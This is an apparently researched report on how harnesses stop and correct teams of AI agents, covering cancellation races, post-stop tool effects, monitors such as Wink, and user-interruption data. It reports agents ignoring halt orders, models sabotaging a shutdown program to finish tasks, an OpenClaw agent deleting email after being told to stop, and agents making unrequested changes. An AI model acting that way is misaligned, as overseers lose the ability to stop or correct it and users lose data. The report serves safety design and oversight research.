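Suppose a harness stops a team by listing the planner's sub-agents and cancelling each one. The following can then happen:

1. The user presses stop, and the harness lists the planner's sub-agents, A and B.
2. Before the order reaches A, A starts a child, D.
3. A and B receive the order and end.
4. Every agent on the list has ended, so the harness reports that the task has stopped. D is still working.

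D is now an orphaned sub-agent, because the agent that started it is gone. Nobody is waiting for its report, but it can still send emails and change files. A second list may not help, since A may have had the only record of D.

The harness can prevent this by blocking new agents for the whole task before it lists the running ones. It has to check the block and record each new agent in a single operation. Otherwise, A's request could pass the check just before the block takes effect, and D could join the list just after the harness has read it.

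*Sema Code* (2026) presents a simpler design in which all the sub-agents share one stop signal with the planner, so the harness doesn't need a list. Sub-agents also can't start their own agents. The designers chose this limit to save context and computing resources, but it also rules out children like D.

There seems to be no published measurement of how often this race occurs in real teams. The closest evidence is in *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), which collects public problem reports about agent software. The reports include complaints that a cancellation failed to reach the deepest active agent, though this race may not have been the cause.

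### Actions that take effect after the stop

Even when a stop order reaches every agent, a tool call that is already running may still take effect. Khan tested this in six open-source frameworks for building agents. The test programs used ordinary functions in place of a language model, so any failure was a software fault or a design choice by the framework's developers. Each function recorded when its effect occurred, with the effect standing in for a real action such as sending an email.

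The table shows whether the effect occurred after the framework had reported a cancellation or a timeout (an automatic stop when a time limit runs out). A worker thread is a separate line of work inside a program. An interruptible function regularly pauses to let other code run. A dash means the test didn't apply or Khan didn't run it.

| Framework | Cancelled, worker thread | Cancelled, interruptible function | Timeout |
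|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | No | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | – | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | No |
| CrewAI | Yes | – | No, but the report came late |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | – | Yes | Yes |

All six frameworks failed at least one cancellation test. If a tool runs in a worker thread, the framework stops waiting for it, but the thread runs to the end. Python can cancel an interruptible function at one of its pauses, whereas LangGraph's JavaScript version reports the cancellation but lets the function keep running. So whether a stop button works can depend on how a developer wrote the tool, which the user can't see.

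The timeout results differ more. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the work had finished, so the time limit didn't stop any of it. OpenAI's framework doesn't allow its built-in time limit to be set on a tool that it can't interrupt. Khan takes this as evidence that developers can avoid the fault.

Each test has a yes-or-no result, and Khan got the same results on at least three separate setups. The tests show that these failures can happen, but they don't measure how often users encounter them. Khan also found that when a framework pauses one action for the user's approval, other actions in the same step can run before the user decides.

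Switching to a more reliable platform solves only part of the problem. Temporal, which companies use for long-running programs, delivers a cancellation only when the running code sends a heartbeat, a regular signal that it is still working. In Khan's test, code without a heartbeat still took effect after the cancellation, but adding a heartbeat prevented this. Temporal documents this behavior.

Khan's fix is SoundGate, a separate program that must approve each tool's action just before it happens. Once someone has cancelled a run, SoundGate rejects all further requests from it, so a leftover thread may keep running but can't send its email. SoundGate blocked every failure that Khan had measured in the six frameworks. In a benchmark of customer-service tasks, it added about a millisecond to each change and blocked no legitimate ones.

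This works only if every tool gets permission from SoundGate before acting. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, its actions go through unchecked, so Khan also tested operating-system rules that let tools contact nothing except SoundGate. The published procedure leaves another small gap, since a tool that gets permission just before the stop can still act just after it.

SoundGate also cancels by run, and Khan didn't test a planner with sub-agents. If each sub-agent had its own run number, the harness would have to find and cancel every run, and it could miss D again. All the agents in a team would need to share one run number.

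### The condition for a complete stop

Zhu and Wang set two conditions for a harness to report that a task has fully stopped. First, nothing can any longer use the agents' authority, meaning the permission to act that they received for the task, to cause a new effect. Second, the harness has accounted for every effect that occurred before then.

Suppose a planner is furnishing an office. Sub-agent A is buying chairs and has started a child, D, which has just sent an order to the supplier. Sub-agent B is making a price list that a colleague has separately requested and authorized. The user stops the task. The planner's process ends, A and B accept the cancellation, and the harness withdraws the planner's login for the supplier. The order is still in the supplier's queue, although everything appears to have stopped.

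| Part of the task | State at the stop | What a complete stop requires |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Running | It ends, and no agent can start new work for the task |
| Sub-agent A | Running | It ends |
| Child D | Running | It ends, even if the planner has no record of it |
| Chair order | In the supplier's queue | The supplier refuses it, or confirms that it had already accepted it |
| Sub-agent B | Working for two people | It continues under the colleague's authority alone |

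Zhu and Wang's method reaches this state in five steps:

1. The harness withdraws the task's authority. From this moment, called the cut, no agent can use it to start other agents or give them access.
2. Every service through which the task can affect the outside world sets up a barrier. In this case, the supplier's ordering system starts refusing orders that rely on the old authority.
3. The harness accounts for every agent, login, scheduled job and waiting order. Each must have ended or expired, met a refusal, moved to another authority, or taken effect before the barrier.
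4. The harness matches the messages that agents and services sent each other with what became of them.
5. If all the evidence is complete, the harness declares the stop complete.

The matching in step 4 is necessary because both ends of a connection can truthfully report that they have nothing waiting while a message is still traveling between them. Let T be the set of messages that used the old authority before the cut, S the set of messages that the senders report, and E the set of messages with a confirmed ending. The condition is

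S = T = E,

with each message appearing exactly once in each set. An ending can be acceptance, refusal or expiry. If the chair order is in S but not in E, the stop isn't complete.

An order already on its way can still go through between the cut and the barrier. The stop can still be complete, provided the supplier confirms when it accepted the order. Even with a complete stop, then, an action may take effect after the user presses the button, and undoing the order would take a compensating action.

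The harness has to move sub-agent B to the colleague's authority without letting it do anything more than before. Ending B would destroy work that the colleague is entitled to, and leaving it alone would let it keep using the first user's authority. If the price list needed permission from both people, B would have to stop.

The harness can also conclude that the stop is incomplete or that it can't tell. It never treats a long silence from the supplier as success. If a service offers no way to refuse late requests or find out what happened to them, the harness can never tell whether the stop is complete.

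Zhu and Wang tested the method with a simulated worker that had already scheduled an action when the stop arrived. The action went through in both runs with only a cancellation, and in one run with a cut but no barrier. The system refused the action in four runs with a barrier, including one after a restart. These runs used no language model or outside service. Zhu and Wang's proof also assumes that the harness has a complete list of the services the task can reach, and few current products are likely to have such a list.

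A company can set up barriers on its own systems but needs a supplier's help to set them up on the supplier's systems. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that an organization can act on all the agents when they are its own, but not when its agents work with other organizations' agents. The law doesn't yet fill this gap. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined 40 laws and other governance documents on AI and found binding rules on stopping in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when work may resume.

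### Does a model stop when told to?

A harness could also tell each agent to stop and rely on the model to obey. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested this with single agents checking a server's disk space, memory and workload. After an agent's first or second command, the test program told it to halt at the operator's request. The order came at the end of a command's output in 20 runs and as a message in the conversation in another 20.

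No agent obeyed the order to stop in any of the 40 runs. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the task. All of them mentioned the order when it came in the conversation but finished the job anyway, and none mentioned it when it came in the command output. The models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, date from 2024, so this result is mainly of historical interest.

Munirathinam later ran the command-output version with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which stopped in 16 of 20 runs. Another test used simulated tools and six models, including the more recent Claude Sonnet 5. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its runs, but the other five models stopped in 8 of their 100 combined runs.

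These low numbers don't show that current models would ignore their users. In the newer tests, the order always came in a tool's output, where an attacker could also have put it, so a model may have good reason not to obey it. Only the two old models received it in the conversation.

*The Pushback Paradox* (Bühler, Exler and colleagues, 2026) tested an instruction given in a user message, in a game without tools. The user told twelve models to wait for a smaller reward instead of taking a larger one early. Claude Opus 4.6 waited in one of 20 games, its successor Opus 4.7 in all 20, and GPT-5-mini in only one. The user gave the instruction at the start, so the study didn't test whether a model would stop partway through a task. But planners often instruct sub-agents through user messages too, so a model update could change whether a sub-agent stops when the planner asks it to.

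The wording of the instruction can matter as much as the model. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues found that some of thirteen models sabotaged a shutdown program to finish a set of problems. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a user instruction to allow the shutdown reduced sabotage to 0% of runs for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave the shutdown priority over everything else.

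An agent could also interfere before anyone asks it to stop. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a more recent test of seven models on software tasks, covers what agents do after they receive a shutdown request and leaves attempts to prevent one for future work.

### What the harness has to enforce

In the test with six models, Munirathinam also had the harness check each tool result for the halt order and end the agent's loop as soon as it appeared. This stopped the agent in all 120 runs, as expected, since the model never got another turn. It shows that a harness can stop an agent without relying on the model to follow the order. A real product should take the order from somewhere only the user and the harness can write to. Otherwise, anyone who could put the halt order on a web page the agent reads could stop the agent.

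To stop a team of agents, the harness has to do more than end one agent's loop. It also has to refuse further actions at the tools, track actions already sent, and block new agents for the task, including any given the old assignment. It shouldn't start a replacement until the old work has ended or can no longer have any effect. When a user stops a sub-agent, Claude Code's documented rules don't prevent a new agent from taking over the same assignment.

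A strict block can prevent cleanup. SoundGate blocks every later action by a cancelled run, so it would also stop that run from cancelling a hotel booking. Restate allows cleanup after a cancellation, but an agent with permission to clean up might use it to continue the task. One solution would be to run the cleanup as a separate task with permission only for specific compensating actions.

The model can still do the work that requires judgment, which is to decide which sub-agents a correction affects, describe what they left unfinished, and suggest repairs. If it makes a mistake here, the user may get a poor summary or lose some useful work, but the stopped agents still can't act. The harness can also make the planner less likely to try to get around the stop. For example, *Agentao* describes recording each cancelled call as a result with an instruction not to attempt the same action by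 other means.

An organization can test all this before relying on it. Homeland Security News Wire's opinion article *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends stand-down drills, which involve ordering agents to stop and then checking that they have lost access and stopped acting. The article insists on testing agents as a team. A demanding drill would give the order while a tool call is running and just as a sub-agent starts a child agent. It would then check the email server and the ordering system instead of relying on the agents' reports.

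## Interruptions in real use: recorded coding sessions and reported incidents

Most of the experiments described so far used corrections that researchers or a program prepared in advance. Recordings of real work show how often and when users correct an agent. Nearly all of these recordings come from programming, and they contain far more evidence about single agents than about teams.

### How often users step in

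*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects coding sessions from developers who installed an open-source logging tool from Entire.io. The tool saves the user's messages and the agent's replies and tool calls, and records which lines of the finished code the agent wrote. The researchers gather the logs that developers publish on GitHub. They first released the collection in April 2026, and by September it had more than tripled to almost 18,000 sessions, with over 229,000 messages from 589 users. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, and 16% came from Entire.io's own project.

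Claude Code users interrupted the agent while it was working in 4.5% of turns. In about 46% of turns, they pushed back after it had finished, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. Interruptions are rarer partly because most turns are short. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, which leaves little time to notice a mistake, and only one turn in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more.

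Users often interrupted just as the agent finished planning. The tool call that ends planning made up 0.1% of all calls but was the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns. Redirecting the agent is easy at this point because it hasn't yet changed any code.

In some sessions, the user's corrections failed. In one, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite being corrected. In another, the user asked the agent to update a project's introductory file, but it started running installation commands. The user interrupted and resent the request word for word.

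The researchers sorted the sessions by how the user behaved:

- An expert nitpicker keeps the same goal and corrects the details of the agent's work.
- A vague requester gives broad instructions and leaves most decisions to the agent.
- A mind changer alters the goal during the session.

Another label covers sessions that fit none of these types. Nitpickers were the most common type. Mind changers accounted for 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, and 8.0% of the other sessions. Benchmarks in which the user replaces the goal therefore seem to test a fairly unusual event, at least in programming. On average, only about three-quarters of a user's sessions matched that user's most common type, so the types describe sessions better than people.

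These labels are approximate. For each question, two of the researchers agreed on labels for 10 examples and then labeled another 90 separately. They chose the same user type in 79% of those 90, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). Language models then labeled the full collection. GPT-5.4 matched the agreed user type in 69 of 100 examples. For pushback, the researchers used a small, cheap model because each label required processing the whole conversation up to that point. It classified messages correctly in 79 of 100 examples, so the figure of 46% could be off by several points. The interruption rate should be more reliable, because an interruption leaves a marker in the log.

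The collection also misses some failures, because the tool doesn't publish the log if a developer abandons everything the agent produced. It may therefore leave out users who interrupted the agent, still didn't get what they wanted and gave up.

### Why experienced users interrupt more

Anthropic studied interruptions among Claude Code users in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without any manual approval in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users.

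The two trends are probably related. A user who approves every action can refuse a wrong one before it happens, and rarely needs to interrupt. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users instead let the agent work for extended periods and step in more often during complex tasks. Anthropic's text, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so part of the change may come from users who wanted fewer requests from the beginning and adjusted the settings.

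The rate also depends on how long turns are. Suppose a user finds a reason to interrupt at 0.5% of tool calls. The chance of an interruption in a turn with n calls is then

1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ,

which is 4.9% for 10 calls and 9.5% for 20. The interruption rate almost doubles, although the agent is no more likely to go wrong at any given call. Experienced users may also assign harder tasks or recognize mistakes sooner, and the two percentages alone can't separate these explanations.

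A low interruption rate doesn't show that an agent is doing well, either, because users interrupt only when they notice a problem. In SWE-chat, sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code introduced 0.47 security flaws per thousand lines, compared with 0.12 in sessions where people wrote all of it, but users interrupted at similar rates in both. Users also can't count on the agent to raise a misunderstanding. Claude Code stopped to ask a question in about 3% of turns, and Baumann and colleagues point out that this is much less often than Anthropic had reported.

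### Wink: redirecting an agent without the user

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to correct Meta's coding agent before an engineer has to. A language model monitors the agent and redirects it when necessary. Each correction comes from software instead of a person and goes to a single agent.

The researchers read hundreds of runs that engineers had marked "Dislike" and identified three classes of misbehavior. In specification drift, the agent doesn't follow an instruction or makes changes that nobody requested. In reasoning problems, it gets stuck in a loop of similar actions. In tool call failures, it repeatedly uses tools incorrectly.

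The researchers then used a model to look for these problems in about 43,000 runs from five weeks of ordinary use, and it found at least one in 29% of them. The agent failed to follow instructions in 16% of runs, misused tools in 14%, made unrequested changes in 7% and got into loops in 5%. The 16% includes runs where the agent ignored the engineer's feedback, but the researchers don't report those separately.

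The agent failed to follow instructions in 13% of runs with Claude Opus 4.5, down from 19% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but loops rose from 2.2% to 3.6%.

Wink corrects a running agent as follows:

1. At regular intervals, the harness sends a record of the run to the monitoring system. The agent keeps working in the meantime.
2. If the system finds a problem, it produces instructions for fixing it.
3. After the agent's next action, the harness adds these instructions to the agent's context. The engineer doesn't see them.

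In one run, an engineer asked for a code review with a particular tool, but the agent started reading the code instead of using the tool. Wink sent the agent a message specifying which tool to use, and the agent then completed the review as requested.

A language model judged that the agent recovered in 91% of runs with one such message and 79% of runs with several. These figures overstate what Wink achieved, because some agents would have recovered anyway. The researchers noticed that guidance sometimes arrived after the agent had already corrected itself. A separate test made a better comparison, between runs in which Wink only looked for problems and runs in which it also sent guidance. Wink found problems in 18.6% of checks without guidance and 15.1% with it, a reduction of less than a fifth.

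Meta also ran a 15-day trial with Wink switched on for half of the agent's traffic. With Wink, engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session and the agent used 5.3% fewer tokens. Nanda and colleagues report no measure of the quality of the finished code, so the trial doesn't show whether engineers had fewer mistakes to correct or overlooked more of them. In some cases of specification drift, the guidance led the agent to stop and consult the engineer, which may have been right but added to the engineer's work.

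Four members of the team also examined a sample of runs in which the agent didn't recover. In 37% of these, the agent had ignored the guidance. If the sample is representative, this happened in roughly 6% of all the runs where Wink intervened. So agents in everyday use sometimes receive an instruction and don't follow it, as Zhou and colleagues found in their experiments. The rate could differ for messages from a person.

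### When the user's own edit is wrong

Developers can also correct an agent by changing the code themselves. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, found that users changed the code in 59% of SWE-chat sessions. Their benchmark, SWE-Touch, released in August 2026, tests what happens when such a change is mistaken.

The main test used 200 software repairs and nine models, each working as a single agent. For each repair, a separate agent tried to write a faulty edit to code the repair depended on. The edits averaged seven lines. When the agent being tested reached that code, the harness inserted the edit and sent a message from a simulated user who was sure the edit was right. This could happen up to three times in a run, and by the third time the user insisted that the agent stop undoing the change.

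The table shows the percentage of repairs that passed the final tests. The last column comes from a control experiment with seven of the models, in which the user's edit was a small step toward the right solution. A dash means the researchers didn't test the model this way.

| Model | No user edit | Faulty edit | Helpful edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2 | 83.3 | – |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5 | 79.2 | 79.7 |
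| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5 | 62.7 | 76.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7 | 66.2 | 76.8 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2 | 70.3 | 75.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8 | 63.8 | 75.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7 | 68.3 | 73.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3 | 64.3 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2 | 40.7 | – |

Faulty edits lowered the success rate by 7.7 percentage points on average, while helpful ones made almost no difference. So the agents could handle someone else's edits to the code, but not always when those edits conflicted with the task. The two strongest models lost less than two points on this benchmark. They lost 10 and 8 points on 25 longer tasks from another benchmark, DeepSWE, but these figures are rough because the sample is so small.

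The researchers then examined 526 runs that had failed after a user's faulty edit, on repairs the same model could normally complete. The user's mistake was still in the finished code in 63% of them, a rate that applies only to failed runs. In another sample of 90 runs, with roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, agents removed or worked against the final edit in 64 (71%). In 18 of those 64 runs, the agent still failed to complete the repair.

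Claude Opus 4.8 kept the user's mistake in 17% of its examined failures, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and both MiniMax models each kept it in more than 70% of theirs. Opus often restored an earlier version of the file and rewrote the code, so the harness could no longer insert the faulty edit. Opus therefore faced fewer of these edits than the other models, which may partly explain why its loss was small.

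An agent may keep a faulty edit for reasons other than obeying the user. When the harness made the edit without a message, success still fell by 1 to 9.5 points for the four models tested. A message without an edit changed the results by −2 to +3 points. Some agents probably never noticed that the code had changed, as happened in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

These results are a good argument against having the agent treat every change the user makes as correct. Always undoing the user's edits would be no better, since many of them are useful. The agent has to separate what the user wants from how the user has tried to achieve it. In the sales report, suppose the user adds a formula for net revenue to A's spreadsheet but subtracts the returns twice. B should use net revenue, because that choice is the user's to make, but it should report the error instead of copying the wrong totals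 into the analysis.

To succeed on SWE-Touch, an agent has to overrule a user who has told it to leave the code alone, and the final tests are the standard for judging the user wrong. An agent at work has no equivalent standard. It would often do better to explain the conflict and wait for an answer, but the benchmark gives no credit for that. Tan and colleagues suggest that developers could train agents to ask for clarification when they need it.

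### The agent that went on deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, reported that an OpenClaw agent had deleted email after she told it to stop. She had asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer to end its processes. The agent later told her that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails.

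Yue blamed compaction, in which the harness replaces a long conversation with a summary. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that the agent then "lost my original instruction." She wasn't certain this was the whole explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had also deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find, but might have missed one.

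The lost instruction could explain why the agent began deleting emails without permission, but not why it continued after Yue sent new messages telling it to stop. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* reports at one point that compaction removed the stop command, but Yue's own words refer only to the original instruction. The harness may have held her messages until the end of the turn, or the model may have received them and carried on. Her wording may also have mattered, since Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* mentions commenters who told her that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop" message.

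The agent's apology doesn't show whether Yue's rule was in its context during the deletions. When she asked whether it remembered the rule, it replied that it did and had violated it. But she had just restated the rule in her question, so the model could have written the same reply either way.

Several established outlets covered the incident but relied on Yue's posts and screenshots, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* uses the word "reportedly". Her account is good evidence that a user can lose control of an agent in this way, because she published the messages and admitted her own mistake. It concerns only one agent, and it can't show how often this happens.

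### The agents that reopened YouTube

The other incident did involve several agents, but the evidence for it is much weaker. On 17 August 2026, Wes Roth, an online AI commentator, posted that he was "yelling" at his agents to stop watching YouTube and get back to work. NDTV (2026) reports that he had given Claude Code access to his computer and let it act without asking for approval. It was building a reference site and a voice assistant for the video game *Escape From Tarkov*. One agent reportedly kept reopening YouTube after Roth tried to close it.

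In Roth's screenshots, the agent that answered him suggested that another agent had opened YouTube in a browser instead of using a tool for reading video transcripts. It then offered to find that agent and "kill" it.

The correction may have reached the planner but not the sub-agent with the browser, since Claude Code relies on the planner to pass corrections on. But the sub-agent may also have received the correction and ignored it, or the planner may have started a new sub-agent with the old assignment. The agents may even have had a good reason to open the videos, since Roth believed they were gathering information about the game and was pleased with the result. The only evidence is his lighthearted post, a few screenshots and his later comments, none of which include the messages between the agents.

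None of the studies described here counts how often corrections fail to reach another agent. Wink's guidance goes straight to the agent that needs it, SWE-Touch uses a single agent, and the reported interruption rates don't record what happened to the user's message afterward. To count these failures, researchers would need the messages between agents from many sessions.

SWE-chat may already contain some of the necessary data. Claude Code started at least one sub-agent in 48% of its sessions, and the logs include the sub-agents' transcripts where the coding tool makes them available. Researchers could find the interruptions made while sub-agents were running, decide which sub-agents each one affected, and check whether the correction appeared in those sub-agents' contexts before they acted again. Baumann and colleagues don't report this analysis.

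## Which agents should be told of a correction

When the user types "use net revenue, not gross" to sub-agent B, someone has to decide which other agents should get the message. No published experiment seems to have compared the options in a team of language-model agents. *An Outlook on the Opportunities and Challenges of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tian, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes human feedback in such teams as largely unexplored and says that passing it between agents in real time makes the problem harder. The best evidence so far comes from older teams of rule-based programs and from single agents that another program corrected.

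A harness could follow one of four rules:

- Tell only the agent addressed. Claude Code comes closest, since Anthropic documents no copy for the planner when the user types to a sub-agent.
- Tell that agent and its planner. PORCHESTRA comes closest, because its sub-agents had to report new messages to the planner in the GAIA2 tests.
- Tell every agent. AGDebugger comes closest, since a developer can send one message to the whole team.
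- Record the change in a shared plan and tell the agents whose work depends on it. Plover has a plan that the user can correct, but only one executor. MACU has a dependency graph, but can't send a new instruction to a running sub-agent. STEAM, a system from the 1990s, comes closest to choosing recipients this way.

### Why the planner needs to know

A planner that hasn't received the correction may request gross revenue from the next sub-agent, undo B's work when combining the results, or put B's net figures next to a table of gross ones.

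Other sub-agents may share the mistake. If B used gross revenue because the planner misread the request, A and C probably received the same misreading in their delegation messages. Tian and colleagues describe this risk for any hub, meaning an agent that many others depend on.

They also simulated how an error passes down a chain. One program chose which of 1,000 genes a second program should use to classify cells. When the researchers corrupted the first program's data, the second program's score fell from 0.46 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, below the 0.38 it scored when it used all the genes. These were ordinary statistical models, and nobody corrected them partway through, but B depends on A's spreadsheet in a similar way.

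### Joint intentions

The idea that team members owe each other news about their shared goal has a long history in AI research. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) uses the example of two drivers in a convoy, one of whom leads until the other recognizes the way home. If each driver has only a private intention to take part, the leader can speed off after realizing that he doesn't know the route, and the follower can pull over once she recognizes it. The convoy can also break up through a misunderstanding, for example if the follower stops because of car trouble and the leader concludes that she now knows the way.

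Levesque and colleagues therefore define a joint commitment in terms of mutual belief, in which each member believes something, believes that the others believe it, and so on. Until the team mutually believes that the goal p has been achieved, is impossible or has lost its purpose, each member must be in one of three states:

- The member doesn't believe that p has been achieved, and wants to achieve it.
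- The member believes that p has been achieved, and wants the team to believe this mutually.
- The member believes that p is impossible, and wants the team to believe this mutually.

A member who privately discovers that the goal is finished or hopeless can therefore stop pursuing it, but has to let the others know.

The user's correction is a different case, because a report on gross revenue is still possible but the user no longer wants it. The theory includes a condition q, the reason for pursuing the goal, which here would be "the user wants gross revenue". Under the 1990 definition, the team can drop the goal once it mutually believes that q is false, but a member who learns this alone has no duty to tell the others. Taken literally, this means B would keep pursuing gross revenue until the whole team knew about the change.

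The version of the theory in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) closes this gap. A member who discovers that the goal is achieved, unachievable or irrelevant must try to make that known to the team. B would then have to tell the planner, and also A and C if they share the goal.

Cohen and Levesque argue in *Teamwork* (1991) that members accept the overhead of acting jointly because it protects the work against some failures and misunderstandings. The 1990 paper assumes that the team can always reach mutual belief, which is hard to guarantee over an unreliable connection. In *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, Friedenberg and Halpern give an example of joint behavior without common belief (another name for mutual belief) and propose weaker conditions. A harness may therefore not have to wait until every agent knows that every other agent has the correction.

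The theory also assumes that a member who believes the goal has changed will act accordingly. The closest a language model comes to learning about the change is having the correction in its context, and InterruptBench showed that agents often fail even then.

### STEAM: when silence costs more than a message

Agents with a duty to inform their team still need a rule for when to send a message. According to *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011), agents in a system Jennings built in 1995 reported that they had achieved a joint goal as soon as they believed it. STEAM, which Tambe built, first compares the cost of a message with the expected cost of silence.

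Tambe developed STEAM for teams of simulated helicopter pilots after earlier teams with hand-written coordination rules failed. In one exercise, a pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle on the route but didn't tell the others, so the company planned an unnecessary detour. In another, the commander flew home alone and left the rest of the company at the battle position.

Suppose an agent learns something that ends a shared task. Let V be the value of ending the task in a coordinated way, τ the probability that the teammates don't already know, C_mt the cost if they carry on without knowing, and C_c the cost of a message. Telling them is worth V − C_c on average, and silence is worth V − τC_mt. The agent should therefore tell them if

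τC_mt > C_c.

In good visibility, a pilot doesn't announce that the team has passed a point on its route, because the others can probably see it and it matters little if they don't. The pilot does announce an enemy tank, even if the others have probably seen it, because a mistake would be so dangerous.

Sometimes the agent isn't sure that the news ends the task. Let δ be the probability that it does, and C_n the cost of a false alarm. The condition becomes

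δτC_mt > C_c + (1 − δ)C_n.

If the condition isn't met, the agent can still warn the others of a threat to the task without telling them to abandon it.

This milder message would suit C's emails, since the user may have wanted net revenue only in the analysis. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the user also meant the emails, and C doesn't know about the correction. On an invented scale of harm, a wrong email counts as 20, a message as 1, and changing the emails unnecessarily as 10. The left side is 0.3 × 1 × 20 = 6 and the right side is 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 8, so ordering C to switch to net revenue isn't worthwhile, but asking it to wait before sending the next email probably is.

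STEAM also limits each message to the team or subteam responsible for the task that has ended, and includes what they need to act on it. When a pilot sees a tank, it tells the others to abandon the flight plan because of the tank and gives the tank's location. A useful correction to the sales team would likewise include the instruction to stop using gross revenue, the reason, and the location of the data on returns and discounts.

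Tambe tested STEAM with four-agent teams under six sets of conditions. A "balanced" team used the rule above, a "cautious" team always communicated, and a "reckless" team communicated only when silence could do serious harm. The balanced and cautious teams completed the mission every time, while the reckless team failed. The cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as the balanced team, and with more than six agents, the available computer could no longer simulate a cautious team in real time. In a second kind of mission, a reckless team succeeded with only one or two messages, but it performed badly when Tambe delayed some of the helicopters.

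These results are good evidence against both telling every agent everything and telling them almost nothing. But STEAM's agents followed hand-written rules and detected many of the changes themselves, and developers had to rate the costs as "low", "medium" or "high". In an office task, the harness or the planner would have to estimate how much harm an uninformed agent could do.

### Objections to telling the planner

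A planner that receives B's correction may apply it too widely, for example to emails that should use gross revenue. The harness can reduce this risk by giving the planner the user's exact words and noting that the user typed them to B during work on the analysis. TellOnce already stores where a rule applies. If the scope is still unclear, the planner can ask the user, which is a small interruption compared with sending every manager a wrong email.

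Corrections also fill up the agents' contexts, which is mainly a reason not to send every correction to every agent. Suppose a user makes 20 corrections of 100 tokens each to a team with a planner and ten sub-agents. Sending them all to every agent adds 2,000 tokens to each of 11 contexts, or 22,000 in total, and most of that text concerns other agents' work. Sending each one only to the planner and the agent it addresses adds 4,000 in total. If even that is too much, the harness can store the current instruction for each part of the work in a shared plan and replace it when the user changes their mind. This also removes the old instruction from the plan, though it would remain in the agents' histories.

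A relayed correction may also be false, for instance because of prompt injection. Levesque and colleagues acknowledge that their theory offers no way to avoid deception, and under their definition a single suspicious member prevents a joint commitment. Claude Code attaches the same warning to genuine and false corrections.

The harness can solve this by copying the correction to the planner, since it received the message directly from the user. The planner then doesn't have to rely on B's account. The copy should carry the user's authority only for what the user wrote. For example, "Use net revenue" doesn't give an agent permission to send an email that is waiting for approval.

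The remaining objection is that a message can disturb work that was going well. A notice to the planner doesn't reach agent A or C unless the planner forwards it, but the planner could stop both unnecessarily. Whether to take that risk depends on how often messages help and how often they do damage.

### When an interruption does more harm than good

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, February 2026) measured both effects. It tested single agents with no user involved, and a second program called a critic decided when to interrupt them.

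Suppose an agent attempts a set of tasks, first without interruptions and then with them. Let p be the share of tasks that it fails without interruptions. Let r be the share of those failures that interruptions turn into successes, and d the share of the original successes that they turn into failures. Interruptions gain pr of all tasks and lose (1 − p)d, so the change in the success rate is

pr − (1 − p)d.

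This is positive when pr + pd > d, which gives

p > d / (r + d).

For example, if interruptions rescue 30% of failing runs and ruin 10% of successful ones, interrupting an agent helps only if it would otherwise fail more than 0.1 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 25% of its tasks. Interruption raises the success rate of an agent that would fail half its tasks by 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.1, or 10 percentage points, but lowers that of an agent that would fail only 20% by 2 points.

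Given one example from a failed run and one from a successful run, the critic in the experiments rated the failed one as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the agent's context. The researchers tried each method with and without an adjustment to the critic's confidence. The table shows the success rate without interruptions, followed by the best rate among the four versions.

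| Benchmark | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 57.0% / 54.7% | 70.3% / 70.3% | 64.0% / 38.5% |
| GAIA (research and tool use) | 18.9% / 14.5% | 34.4% / 31.1% | 46.7% / 16.7% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 5.8% / 8.6% | 14.7% / 15.8% | 16.1% / 16.6% |

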